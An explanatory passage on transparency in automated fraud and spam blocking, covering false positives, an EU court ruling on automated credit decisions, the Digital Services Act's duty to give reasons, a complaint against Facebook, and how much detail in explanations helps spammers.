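These measures also affect honest people whom the detector flags by mistake. In the earlier payment example, a bank that hid its reasons would be hiding them from about eleven honest customers for every fraudster. Hiding a block is worse for honest people than refusing openly, because someone who doesn't know that a message never arrived can't complain.

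European law limits how much companies can withhold about automated decisions. The EU Court of Justice's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) describes a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit score. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to understand and challenge the decision. CDBF's legal commentary *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* explains that the company has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied. It can show trade secrets to a court or authority, which weighs the two sides' interests. The case concerned credit, but a bank that automatically refuses customers over suspected fraud might face a similar demand.

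The Digital Services Act, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires online platforms and other hosting services to give users reasons for removing or demoting their content or suspending their account. If the service has the user's contact details, it must give the reasons by the day the restriction starts. "Deceptive high-volume commercial content" is exempt. A service could therefore hide bulk spam without telling the spammer, but it would normally have to tell someone whose ordinary posts it hid by mistake.

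Whether platforms comply is disputed. In a 2025 complaint to the Irish regulator, *April 2025 Beschwerde Moderationsentscheidungen gegen Facebook Art. 17 und 24 DSA*, the German civil rights group GFF alleges that Facebook systematically fails to give users adequate reasons for its moderation decisions.

How much an explanation of a blocked message helps an attacker depends on the feature it names. If a platform tells a spammer that it blocked a message because of a phrase, the spammer will leave the phrase out of the next one. If it says that the account is only a week old, the spammer needs time or money to get past the obstacle. An honest newcomer can't make the account older, so the platform also has to offer another way to challenge the decision, such as an identity check.
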